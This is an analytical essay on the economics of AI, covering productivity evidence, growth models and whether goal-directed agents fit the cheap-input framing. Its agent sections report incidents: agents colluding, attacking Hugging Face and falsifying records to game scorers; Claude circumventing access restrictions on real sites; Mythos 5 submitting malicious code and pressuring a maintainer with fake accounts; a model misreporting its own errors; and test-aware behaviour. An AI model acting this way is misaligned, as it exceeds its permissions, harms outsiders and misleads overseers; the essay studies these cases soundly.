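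In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

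| Stage of the work | Output after adopting AI, as a multiple of before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 |

Coding activity rose by 180 per cent and releases by 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. New apps have multiplied since mid-2025, especially on Apple's store, but total use of newly launched apps hasn't risen on any of the four. A growing share of new apps has hardly any users. This may mean that the extra apps are poor, or that people need time to discover them.

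GitHub and the app stores don't show most of the software that companies write for their own use. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a company that writes such software. In June 2025 its technology chief told them to double their pull requests within a year. Little changed when the order came, but they reached the target in the tenth month. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI and kept rising with practice, mostly in newer projects and barely at all in old ones. The company set no limit on how much AI its developers could use, so the paper treats the gains as an upper bound, not as typical of the industry.

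The cheap-input framing correctly identifies reviewing as the complement here, since more code needs more reviewing, and the load on each reviewer doubled. But the company then automated much of the reviewing too. Within months, automated review covered more changes than human review did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is some reassurance about quality, though mistakes that nobody notices don't get reversed.

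### Weak links

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to how poorly one stage of the work substitutes for another. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output at one stage and human effort at the next, so a lot of extra code can't make up for a shortage of people to test it.

Economists call such stages weak links. They also call the idea the O-ring theory, after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Conversable Economist (2026) quotes the Stanford economist Charles Jones's favourite example. Today's desktop computers are roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, but their users are not 100 million times as productive, and American growth has stayed at about 2 per cent a year.

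Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give a formula for what happens if machines become infinitely good at one part of the economy:

new output ÷ old output = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Here s is that part's share of national income, and σ, which is below 1, is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Software is about 2 per cent of the American economy, so infinitely productive software would add about 2 per cent to output if σ is 0.5 and less than 1 per cent if it is 0.3, the value they prefer. If AI took over all cognitive work, which they put at a third of national income, output would rise by less than a fifth if σ is 0.3, rise by half if it is 0.5, and more than triple if it is 0.75.

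The figures are low partly because the formula holds the output of all other tasks fixed, which means the people who used to do the cognitive work do nothing afterwards. If they all moved to the remaining tasks and were as productive there as the people already doing them, the gain at 0.3 would be about 78 per cent. That is too high, since a tax lawyer can't quickly become an electrician, but assuming that everyone stays idle makes the estimate too low.

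Weak links also reduce Anthropic's estimate. Its method assumes that a task's share of spending stays the same however cheap the task becomes, which is equivalent to setting σ to 1. If σ is below 1, the share shrinks as the task gets cheaper, and each further fall in cost brings a smaller gain.

### Light bulbs, dynamos and microscopes

In a 2025 Federal Reserve paper, summarised in Rinehart's *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy* (2026), Martin Baily and three co-authors sorted technologies by how they raise output. Technologies like the light bulb raise productivity while people adopt them, and then the gain stops growing. Those like the dynamo have their full effect only after firms reorganise, as factories did around electric motors. Those like the microscope improve invention itself and can permanently raise the growth rate. Generative AI seems to resemble both the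 dynamo and the microscope.

Acemoglu's calculation treats AI as a cheaper way to do existing tasks. He left out reorganisation and new kinds of work, and set aside AI's effect on science because he thought large advances unlikely within ten years. MIT Sloan reports that he says new discoveries, or a larger share of affected tasks, would change his estimate considerably. Aghion and Bunel also left discovery out of their cost-saving calculation. As a check, they assumed that AI would repeat an earlier technology wave, and got an extra 1.3 percentage points of growth a year if it matches electricity in 1920s Europe and 0.8 if it matches American computing around 2000.

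In mathematics, the large advances took about two years. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, a question about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the late 1970s. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, appeared the same month.

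The cost-saving formula gives almost no value to AI that proves theorems, because countries spend so little on mathematicians. If a country spends 0.01 per cent of its income on proving theorems and AI does the work for free, the gain is 0.01 per cent. That is fair as bookkeeping, but the wage bill doesn't measure what a theorem is worth, because anyone can use it without paying once it has been proved.

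Counting new theorems would be no better a measure than counting new apps, because both need people with time to use them. Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist, wrote in a November 2026 blog post that one AI-assisted paper would have been a top result of 2025, and that he had almost forgotten it within days.

Models of growth handle discovery differently. In the version that Jones and Tonetti use,

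growth rate of ideas = constant × research effort ÷ (stock of ideas)³

The cube is there because new ideas get harder to find. Suppose AI made research ten times as productive, once. Ideas would at first grow ten times as fast. As the easier ones ran out, growth would fall back to its old rate, and the stock of ideas would end up about 2.15 times as large as it would otherwise have been (the cube root of ten). Growth would stay higher only if research kept getting cheaper. So a single fall in the price of discovery would act like a very large, slow saving if ideas get harder to find this quickly, but nobody could work out its size from the research budget.

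Mathematics is probably also the easiest science to speed up. The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45 per cent of OpenAI's papers came with code that a computer can check, which removes one weak link. Aghion and Bunel note that somebody still has to run the experiments for new materials. Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) adds that people still have to decide which hypothesis to test.

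### The case for explosive growth

The calculation about ideas left out a feedback. A richer economy can pay for more research, and if machines do the research, the economy can build more researchers. Arguments for explosive growth, usually meaning 30 per cent a year or more, start from there:

1. Today, doubling the number of machines without doubling the number of workers adds much less than double the output.
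2. If machines can do every task, doubling the machines doubles the output.
3. People invest part of that output in more machines, so the economy grows about as fast as it can copy them.
4. The machines also do research, which makes the next ones better, so growth itself speeds up.

Some forecasts of this kind predict less than explosive growth. Acemoglu cites Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, whose baseline scenario has output doubling in ten years, or growing about 7 per cent a year. In their more aggressive scenario, output quadruples over the same period, or grows about 15 per cent a year.

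Jones and Tonetti accept the logic but expect the effect to be slow, because growth explodes only when the last weak links disappear. If machines keep improving as they have across American business since 1950, growth reaches 2.5 per cent by 2075. If the whole economy automates as the computer industry has, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. In the model, income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks still need people. No economy can have infinite income, so this result mostly shows that the model omits limits such as land and energy. If some tasks do always need people, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at half a per cent a year.

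The blog Bayesian Investor (2026) replies that growth will reach at least 30 per cent by 2040 because automation will come earlier than Jones and Tonetti assume. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) also traces most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. The evidence from software supports both sides. The number of releases has risen far less than the amount of code, as the weak-link model implies, but at the company that He and colleagues studied, once reviewing became a bottleneck, software took over much of it within months.

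The weak-link forecasts rest on how fast firms automated tasks in the past, which Jones and Tonetti measured by asking ChatGPT, a step they call "heroic". They didn't estimate how many tasks will always need people, but tried three values to illustrate the possibilities. In the slower scenario, the three values give indistinguishable paths for the next 75 years. If that scenario is right, growth figures won't show in our lifetimes whether the last weak links will disappear.

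## Does AI that pursues goals break the framing's assumptions?

Acemoglu, Jones and Tonetti disagree about how many tasks machines will take over, but in all their models a machine is something a firm buys and puts to work, like a lathe. This description works well enough for software that labels scans, but less well for software that is asked to fix a fault and picks what to read, which programs to run and when to stop.

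### Agency, autonomy and goal-directedness

A system can have a lot of one of these three properties and hardly any of another, though people often use the three words interchangeably.

- **Goal-directedness** is how far a system changes what it does in order to reach the same outcome. You can test for it by blocking the system's usual route and seeing whether it finds another.
- **Agency** is the capacity to choose actions and carry them out. The wider the range of actions, the more agency the system has.
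- **Autonomy** is how much a system does before a person checks it.

A traffic light on a timer has a lot of autonomy but no goal, since it would keep changing even if somebody closed the road. A navigation app has a goal and would find another route, but it has almost no agency because the driver steers the car.

| System | Goal-directedness | Agency | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Holds one temperature, but has no other method if the boiler breaks | Switches a boiler on and off | Months |
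| Navigation app | Finds a new route when a road closes | Only advises | None, since the driver makes every turn |
| Chess program | Plays to win against any reply | Moves pieces on a board | One game |
| Robotaxi | Reaches an address through changing traffic | Drives a car | One trip, with remote staff on call |
| Coding agent | Tries another fix when a test fails | Edits files and runs programs | Minutes to a day or more |
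| Research agent | Drops experiments that fail and designs new ones | Runs experiments and starts other agents | Days |

None of these definitions requires consciousness. A coding agent pursues a goal in the sense that it keeps trying until the tests pass.

The cheap-input framing fits the thermostat, which provides cheap temperature control. Further down the table, six assumptions that forecasters usually make become doubtful.

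### The input has no aims of its own

Coal does nothing until somebody burns it, so a forecaster who knows what buyers want knows what the coal will be used for. The uses of AI agents are less certain because developers don't specify an agent's goals directly. Hadfield and Koh explain in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) that developers train a neural network to predict text, then adjust it using people's ratings, written principles or rewards for success. The resulting agent behaves as if it is optimising something, but nobody can be sure what. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained a model to write insecure code, and it also began recommending a hired assassin to a user with marital troubles.

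The largest real case came in July 2026, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could break into software. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and joined it anyway.

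METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. Many had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible, so they could pass only by fooling the scorer. They also wrongly assumed that the scorer would read the records of their work. About 7 per cent of the records METR evaluated contained falsifications, all small.

Three investigators did this work over six days at OpenAI, and they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Their data was also missing some of the communication of the agents they studied. The broad numbers are probably sound, but any account of the studied agents' motives relies heavily on what those agents wrote about themselves.

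The best reply is that none of this shows the agents had an aim that OpenAI hadn't given them. OpenAI asked for passing scores, and the agents pursued them. A salesman on commission may mislead customers for a similar reason. Economists call the resulting expense an agency cost, which is what you spend on monitoring someone who acts for you, plus what you lose when they don't do what you wanted. The reply seems right about the cause, but the problem for forecasting remains because, unlike coal, an agent has an agency cost, which its price leaves out and which may be larger than the price itself.

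### The buyer decides how the input is used

Some departures from instructions are much more ordinary. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, or worked around restrictions on data and on its own web access. Some of the sites belonged to American federal, state and local agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that in one case a Claude model wrote to a local police department, saying it might have information about a homicide.

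Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal and the conduct much less serious than in its earlier security incidents. But it is judging its own product, and outsiders can't easily check because it withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request.

Buyers can respond by limiting an agent's access, as firms do with new employees. Anthropic did this during testing by restricting some kinds of internet access. Such limits restore the buyer's control but also reduce what the agent can do, so the forecaster has to decide whether to forecast the restricted or the unrestricted product.

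The loss of control is less obvious when an agent does the shopping. Cheap search should give people better matches and make sellers compete harder, and Hadfield and Koh expect some of that. But the agent works from an imperfect version of what its owner wants. If 10,000 shoppers each misjudge a product's value by 10 per cent, in random directions, their average is off by about 0.1 per cent and the price hardly moves. If 10,000 agents run on one model that overrates the product by 10 per cent, the average is off by the full 10 per cent, and the price no longer reflects what people want.

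Hadfield and Koh also describe a model by Annie Liang in which AI "clones" look for partners on people's behalf. A clone can search an endless pool at almost no cost. Yet when enough traits matter, even small errors in how clones represent people leave those people worse off than if they had met just two candidates in person. A forecaster who counted only the fall in the price of search would wrongly predict that people would be better off. In another model that Hadfield and Koh cite, however, agents' mistakes change the demand that sellers face and push prices down by enough to leave consumers better off.

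### The buyer keeps the judgment

In Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's account, the machine predicts and a person supplies the judgment, which means working out what each outcome is worth. Hadfield and Koh quote an instruction from the AI executive Mustafa Suleyman to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. It has no rules about pestering customers or copying a rival's design. Hadfield and Koh compare such instructions to a contract, which can never cover every situation. The agent has to settle whatever the instruction leaves out, and that takes judgment, such as deciding how bad it is to annoy a supplier compared with missing the target.

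In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, saw an agent act outside a test exercise. The agent, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, had been asked to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs it took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says that no harm resulted. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute was then testing models under deliberately permissive conditions, with internet access on and some safety filters off. Internet access is no longer standard in its cybersecurity tests.

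The model's reasoning treated the maintainer as a simulated character. To test how firmly it held this view, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the episode in a simulation and edited the notes the model had carried forward from earlier work. After about four edits suggesting that the maintainer was a real outsider, the model, if asked, usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Even after sixteen edits, it attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

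Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of motivated reasoning. They compiled 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave about the maintainer, all of which supported the conclusion that let the work continue. They suspect that training rewards models for finishing tasks, but they had little information about the training and say their evidence is indirect.

Somebody defending the framing could point to the other 22 runs, in which the explicit instruction worked. It might work better in the original request, where a buyer would normally put it. So a buyer can keep much of the judgment by writing it down in advance, but only for dangers they have thought of. The appeal of an agent is that the buyer doesn't have to think of everything. A 12 per cent failure rate is also far too high for an instruction of this kind.

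### Quality can be seen at purchase

Forecasting from a fall in price assumes that buyers know what they get for their money. The bus company with the breakdown sensors can check within months whether its predictions are any good. But a company whose AI agent has spent a month dealing with suppliers may not be able to judge the work even afterwards, just as a driver may never know whether the car needed the new gearbox the garage recommended. Economists call such services credence goods.

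An agent's answers about whether an action is harmful don't reliably predict whether it will take that action. Of the seven models that Järviniemi and colleagues replayed, six often attacked in situations where, when asked separately, they said that attacking would harm real people.

Testing the agent is more informative, but the results are hard to interpret. The researchers ran eight models through 100 simulated security challenges and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60 per cent of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent. Four others ranged from 0.3 to 8 per cent, and two never did. Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected far more often that they were in a test of their alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developers intend. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 per cent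 of runs. The researchers therefore can't say how much of the improvement would hold outside a test. For GPT-6 Astra, the test may instead have overstated the attack rate. Its reasoning stated in 89 per cent of runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated, so it may have attacked because it took the whole exercise to be fake.

Even without these complications, testing can rule out only fairly common failures. If an agent completes 300 trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent. A company that gives it a million tasks a year could see 10,000 failures.

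Some evidence suggests that serious failures are rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four earlier cases in which Claude gained access to outsiders' systems during security tests. Its instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the test setup had mistakenly connected it to the internet. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as bad. But a first, narrower search had missed one of the four, and Claude itself reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the wider scan flagged. The transcripts also come largely from tests and training, so customers can't use four in 481 million as a failure rate.

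A buyer has an advantage over an employer because every copy of a model is the same. A record built up by millions of users is therefore evidence about the copy you are about to buy, much as Waymo's 56.7 million miles are evidence about its next taxi. The record loses much of its value when the developer releases a new version, which currently happens every few months.

### The number of decision-makers is fixed

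In the umbrella example, cheap forecasts let the same people make more decisions. With AI agents, whoever pays for the computing can add new decision-makers within minutes.

Adding more agents also changes how they behave. The 1,200 agents in the OpenAI test sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and soon divided the work among themselves. METR estimates that one coordinating agent sent about 10 per cent of all assignments during its active periods, and in a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that traced back to it. Some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own task to get information for the others. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes how the agent that started the message board handed its work to a successor with more resources when its own computing budget ran low.

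Hadfield and Koh accept that standard economic models describe AI agents well in one respect, because the models describe optimisers and AI agents are optimisers. They doubt that agents can simply take the place of people in those models, because small differences between a person and an agent can grow when many agents respond to one another. Pricing software is an early example. In simulations, independent pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level. Researchers also found signs of this among German petrol stations, where algorithmic pricing arrived in 2017.

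Agents may also be able to read each other's programs, which people can't do. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate. Both do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each does better by cheating, whatever the other chooses. If they play once, economists expect both to cheat. Suppose instead that each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical and cheats otherwise. Both programs cooperate, and neither player gains by submitting a different one, because the other player's program would then cheat. If the players are two shops setting prices, they gain from cooperating, but their customers pay more.

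AI agents make forecasting difficult because it is hard to know how many independent decision-makers there are. Ten thousand shopping agents with the same bias amount to roughly one decision-maker, and agents that OpenAI meant to keep separate acted together. The number of agents alone isn't the problem. OpenAI launched every one of its agents and could have stopped them, and economists can already handle a company that adds a thousand decision-makers by hiring temps.

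### The input does not help produce its successor

Inputs have long helped to produce more of themselves. Steam engines pumped water out of the mines that supplied their coal, and engineers design computer chips on computers. This makes prices fall faster, and AI that speeds up discovery could take the process much further. By itself, that would make forecasters' calculations harder without changing the kind of problem they face.

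The problem changes if the input also affects what its successor does. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes in which machines can make either goods for people or copies of themselves. A few "mutant" machines copy themselves faster than they should. If one machine in a million is a mutant and mutants multiply 10 per cent faster than the rest in each generation, they are half of all machines after about 145 generations. In the model's stable outcomes, mutants take over completely, all economic activity consists of machines making machines, and human consumption falls to zero. Markets don't correct this, because buyers can't reliably tell mutants from other machines, so prices don't reflect the difference.

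This is the least tested of the six challenges. A real AI model needs chips, electricity and a developer who decides to train the next one, and an owner whose machines produce nothing for sale has a strong reason to investigate. The theoretical model still shows that this reassurance depends on people being able to tell a good successor from a bad one. The difficulty of judging quality at purchase therefore matters more when the buyer is an AI developer.

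### Could people just keep to tools?

Most of these worries disappear if AI only advises and people act. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested building AI as a tool, like a map service that suggests a route and leaves the driving to you. The essayist Gwern Branwen replied in "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs" (2016) that this restriction would not last.

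Competition is one reason firms may let software act without human approval. Suppose a person needs 30 seconds to approve each of the software's suggestions. In an eight-hour day that person can approve 960, however fast the software gets. At $60 an hour, each approval costs 50 cents, while the suggestion itself may cost a fraction of a cent. A rival that lets the software act by itself avoids both the delay and the expense. Trading firms did this when they let programs buy and sell shares in far less time than a person needs to read a price.

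The other reason developers build AI that acts is that choosing actions makes a system more capable. A system does better when it can decide what to look up, which calculation to run next or which examples to learn from than when it has to answer from whatever it is given. Developers who want only a better adviser will still end up training it to act. Coding tools, for example, have gone from autocomplete to agents that run the tests themselves.

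Gwern's argument about competition follows from the cheap-input framing. When suggestions become nearly free, human approval makes up almost all of the cost of a decision, so firms look for ways to use less of it. A forecaster who uses the framing should therefore expect firms to give up the control that the framing assumes they keep.

How far firms let AI act on its own depends on more than cost. American insurance rules still require a physician to do the final reading of a scan, although software could do some of that work alone. For a long time, the law or a firm's fear of being sued can outweigh the pressure Gwern identifies.

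### Is AI capital or labour?

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, thinks that training in economics makes people worse at reasoning about AI able to do everything people can do. In a 2025 essay he argued that economists have one set of intuitions for capital and another for labour, and that understanding such AI would require both at once.

Economists expect firms to keep building a machine that earns more than it costs until its earnings fall to its cost. They don't expect population growth to drive wages to zero, because newcomers also start businesses, invent things and buy what others make. Firms could manufacture Byrnes's future AI as they do machines, and it would find new work as people do. Suppose one system does work worth $50 an hour and costs $5 an hour to run. Working round the clock, it would earn about $394,000 a year after running costs, so if it cost $100,000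 to build, it would pay for a second one in about three months. This growth soon stops if the value of the work falls quickly as more systems arrive, but if the value holds up, as it has for people, the systems keep multiplying and the economy isn't near any equilibrium a forecaster could use.

Byrnes also thinks economists are too quick to assume trade. Comparative advantage shows that a strong party and a weak one can both gain by trading, but not that the strong one will trade when it could take what it wants.

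Economists and other readers raised objections. Some said that economists already have the idea of human capital (skills people build by investing in them) and know that crowded cities can make workers more productive, so if some economists forget this when they talk about AI, the fault may be theirs and not that of economics. Others thought the real disagreement was over whether such AI will exist within a decade or so, which academics in most fields doubt. Byrnes answered that people plan for the climate of 2100, so a later date would be no reason to ignore such AI.

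The most interesting objection was that people produce things in order to consume, so it is unclear who would buy what billions of AI workers make. Byrnes replied that a billionaire who spends a fortune on rockets instead of films keeps the economy going just as well, and that an AI with a large project would also buy what it needed. His reply works only if the AI controls the spending. If an owner collects the earnings and decides how to use them, economists can still treat the AI as the owner's property, however clever it is. So whether AI counts as capital or labour depends on whether it has aims of its own and the means to act on them.

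A few economists have changed their categories of inputs. Jakub Growiec, for example, divides them into hardware, which does physical work, and software, which processes information. A driver's hands and car are hardware, while the driver's mind and the program that replaces it are software. This division makes it easier to say what AI substitutes for, but it leaves open who is in charge.

### Normal technology

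In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, and reject the view that it is something like a new species. Those earlier technologies changed a great deal, but over decades, as firms and laws adapted, and under human control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more jobs to consist of specifying what AI should do and overseeing it. Buyers would then still supply the judgment, but because people work to keep it that way, not because the technology ensures it.

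Narayanan and Kapoor respond to each kind of misbehaviour described above. They argue that engineers already know how to control unreliable components, by giving each one only the access it needs, monitoring it and building in automatic cut-offs. Firms have reason to use these methods, they say, because badly controlled AI loses customers. Their example is self-driving cars, where companies with poor safety records dropped out. They also argue that no one would put an AI system in charge of something important before it had worked reliably on less important tasks.

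The 2026 incidents can be read as support for Narayanan and Kapoor's view. They happened mostly in tests, the developers and the AISI investigated them, and both tightened their controls afterwards. But the last step of the argument assumes that good conduct on small things predicts good conduct on large ones. Järviniemi and colleagues could not rule out that newer models behave better partly because they treat the situation as a possible test. If so, a clean record is weaker evidence than Narayanan and Kapoor need. Their view also doesn't support using the cheap-input framing to forecast. They expect slow change because organisations have to rebuild themselves, which forecasters who reasoned from the price of electricity overlooked.

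Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans went further in a 2025 article in *Science*, arguing that it is a mistake to see large models as agents at all. They class them as cultural and social technologies, like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered. A language model condenses what millions of people have written, much as a market price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know. On this view, the aims in a model's output reflect the aims of the people who wrote its training text.

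This describes a model trained only to predict text rather well. It is less convincing for a model that developers have also trained with rewards for finishing tasks and connected to tools. When the agents in the OpenAI test were blocked, they looked for another way in, which a library does not do. Farrell and his co-authors could answer that the developers supplied the rewards and the tools, so people are still responsible for the result. That seems right about who should pay for the damage, but a forecaster still has to predict what the system will do, and knowing who is at fault doesn't help with that.

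## Can AI agents be treated as cheap labour or cheap transactions?

An economist who accepts that an AI agent is more than cheap prediction can still describe it as making a different input cheaper. The most obvious input is labour, but it could also be the searching and bargaining that go into a purchase, or delegation, which means getting somebody else to do a task properly.

The Toronto economists have themselves compared AI to cheap labour. In their 2025 article for the IMF's magazine, Agrawal and colleagues ask readers to imagine an island with millions of geniuses who are expert in everything people can do on a computer, never stop working and accept modest wages. The island might make many services cheap, but it might also put professionals out of work and give great power to the few companies or countries that controlled access to it.

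The economists go back to prediction and judgment for their forecasts. They think call-centre wages may rise in India relative to the United States, because AI supplies the predictions that weaker staff lack. They also think more innovation could move to the United States, where many people with good judgment study and work. Neither forecast fits the island, because geniuses who can do anything on a computer could answer customers without a call centre and pick promising experiments without a scientist.

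### A model with geniuses in it

*Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) models two kinds of worker. Routine workers, such as paralegals applying precedent, reason from what people already know, while geniuses work out each answer from scratch. The economists took the idea from a story about the mathematician John von Neumann, who was given a puzzle with a neat shortcut and solved it instantly by summing an infinite series.

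Questions lie along a line of length 1, and people know the answer to one question, in the middle. If d is a question's distance from that known answer, the three kinds of worker produce these values:

- **Routine worker:** 1 − d/q, falling to nothing at distance q, where a guess becomes useless
- **Human genius:** 1 − ηd²
- **AI genius:** 1 − η_AI d²

Here η and η_AI measure how much effort a new answer takes for human and AI geniuses, respectively. The economists assume that AI geniuses need at least as much effort as human ones, and that the supply of AI geniuses is effectively unlimited. The table uses the made-up values q = 0.4, η = 2 and η_AI = 3.

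| Distance from the known answer | Routine worker | AI genius | Human genius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Before AI, a manager with only a few human geniuses sends them first to questions at distance 0.4, where routine workers stop being useful. When AI geniuses arrive, the manager at first keeps the routine workers on the same questions. AI takes the questions at intermediate distances, and the human geniuses move to the most distant ones, where their lead over AI is largest. In the long run the manager reconsiders who does what, and AI takes all of the routine workers' questions too.

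AI displaces every routine worker whenever η_AI is no more than 1/q², which is 6.25 here, so it could do this even if it needed three times as much effort as a human genius. The economists write in their abstract that routine workers may be completely displaced if AI comes close to human geniuses in efficiency, but their condition is much easier to meet. In the model, q is below 0.5 and η is at most 4, so any AI that matches the human geniuses meets the condition automatically.

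The supply assumption matters more than the efficiency of the AI. If AI geniuses were scarce, the manager would use them as he used scarce human geniuses, and routine workers would keep the easy questions. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate that nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist. But that is an upper bound for agents running on cheap AI models, which are not the geniuses in the economic model.

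The model also leaves out wages and the price of running the AI. Close to the known answer, a routine worker and an AI genius produce nearly the same value, so in practice the choice between them would depend on those two figures. The model assumes that AI never beats the best people, which the AI proofs of 2026 make doubtful for mathematics. If AI geniuses became better than human geniuses, there would be no questions left on which the humans had an advantage.

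Ide and Talamàs (2023) model firms in which less knowledgeable people do routine work and pass the exceptions to more knowledgeable "solvers". In their model, AI that can work by itself mostly benefits the most knowledgeable people, while AI that can only advise benefits the least knowledgeable. So to predict who benefits, a forecaster needs to know how much autonomy firms will give an AI system, as well as its price and ability. *The Economics of Superabundant AI* (Garicano, 2025) describes the evidence on displacement as mixed.

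### Would an employer accept the work?

If agents are cheap labour, an employer should be able to give them a job and accept the result. Epoch AI tested this on its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the first full round, published in October, in which models did tasks such as designing graphics and planning research. Staff scored the results against the standards they apply to colleagues, and 100 per cent would mean that Epoch could safely hand over the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average scores, both 65 per cent.

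In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. An expert has to catch such mistakes, so a result that meets 65 per cent of the standard doesn't save 65 per cent of the labour.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch tested six models in November, including newer ones from both companies, and that none met the standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

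AI's failure on every task is slightly misleading, because Epoch removes tasks that AI has mastered. Before publishing the October results, Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 usually got right the first time, and it now partly automates that step. A test built this way will keep showing failures even as AI does more of the work.

Other tests give very different answers:

- **Accounting:** Mercor, a company that recruits experts to train and test AI, gave 12 junior accountants simplified versions of tasks from its own benchmark. Barton (2026), in *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, reports that they averaged about 37 per cent. Claude Opus 5 scored 100 per cent in all 20 attempts, each in under ten minutes.
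- **Freelance projects:** Evaluators compared AI's work with that of paid professionals on jobs such as architecture and video editing. The best agent matched the professional on 2.5 per cent of projects when the test came out, and Fable 5 later reached 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.
- **Research:** Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. The best achieved 15 per cent of the paper's improvement, after using thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

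The main difference seems to be how precisely the task is defined. Hong and colleagues saw the same pattern within their own test, where models did better at coding and data analysis than at work with no clear specification. A company can therefore get cheap labour by specifying the work in detail, but writing the specification is often the harder part of the job.

### Agents that shop and bargain

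Ronald Coase explained in 1937 that firms exist partly because using a market is costly. Peyman Shahidi and four co-authors apply this idea to AI agents in "The Coasean Singularity?" (2025). They expect agents to reduce the cost of searching, bargaining and contracting, and people to use them when the effort saved outweighs any loss in decision quality.

For example, comparing garages could save the bus company $60 on a repair, but it takes $80 of staff time, so nobody does it. With an agent that does it for $2, the company compares garages for every repair. The framing correctly implies more searching, and many deals once too small to bother with become worthwhile.

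If preparing a quote takes $10 of a mechanic's time and a garage wins one job in three, it spends $30 on quotes for each job it wins. If every customer's agent asks fifty garages, each garage wins one job in fifty on average and spends $500 per job. Garages would then charge for quotes, ignore agents or let software do the quoting. Shahidi and colleagues expect this kind of congestion, and expect some sellers to obscure their prices. They leave open whether people will be better off overall.

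Experiments suggest another problem, which is that AI agents don't necessarily search widely even when they can do so for almost nothing. Lower search costs improve the match between buyer and seller only if agents use them to consider more offers. In 2025 Microsoft researchers released Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market in which AI agents buy from other AI agents. Every model they tested strongly favoured the first offer it received, so sellers gained 10 to 30 times as much from answering quickly as from offering something better.

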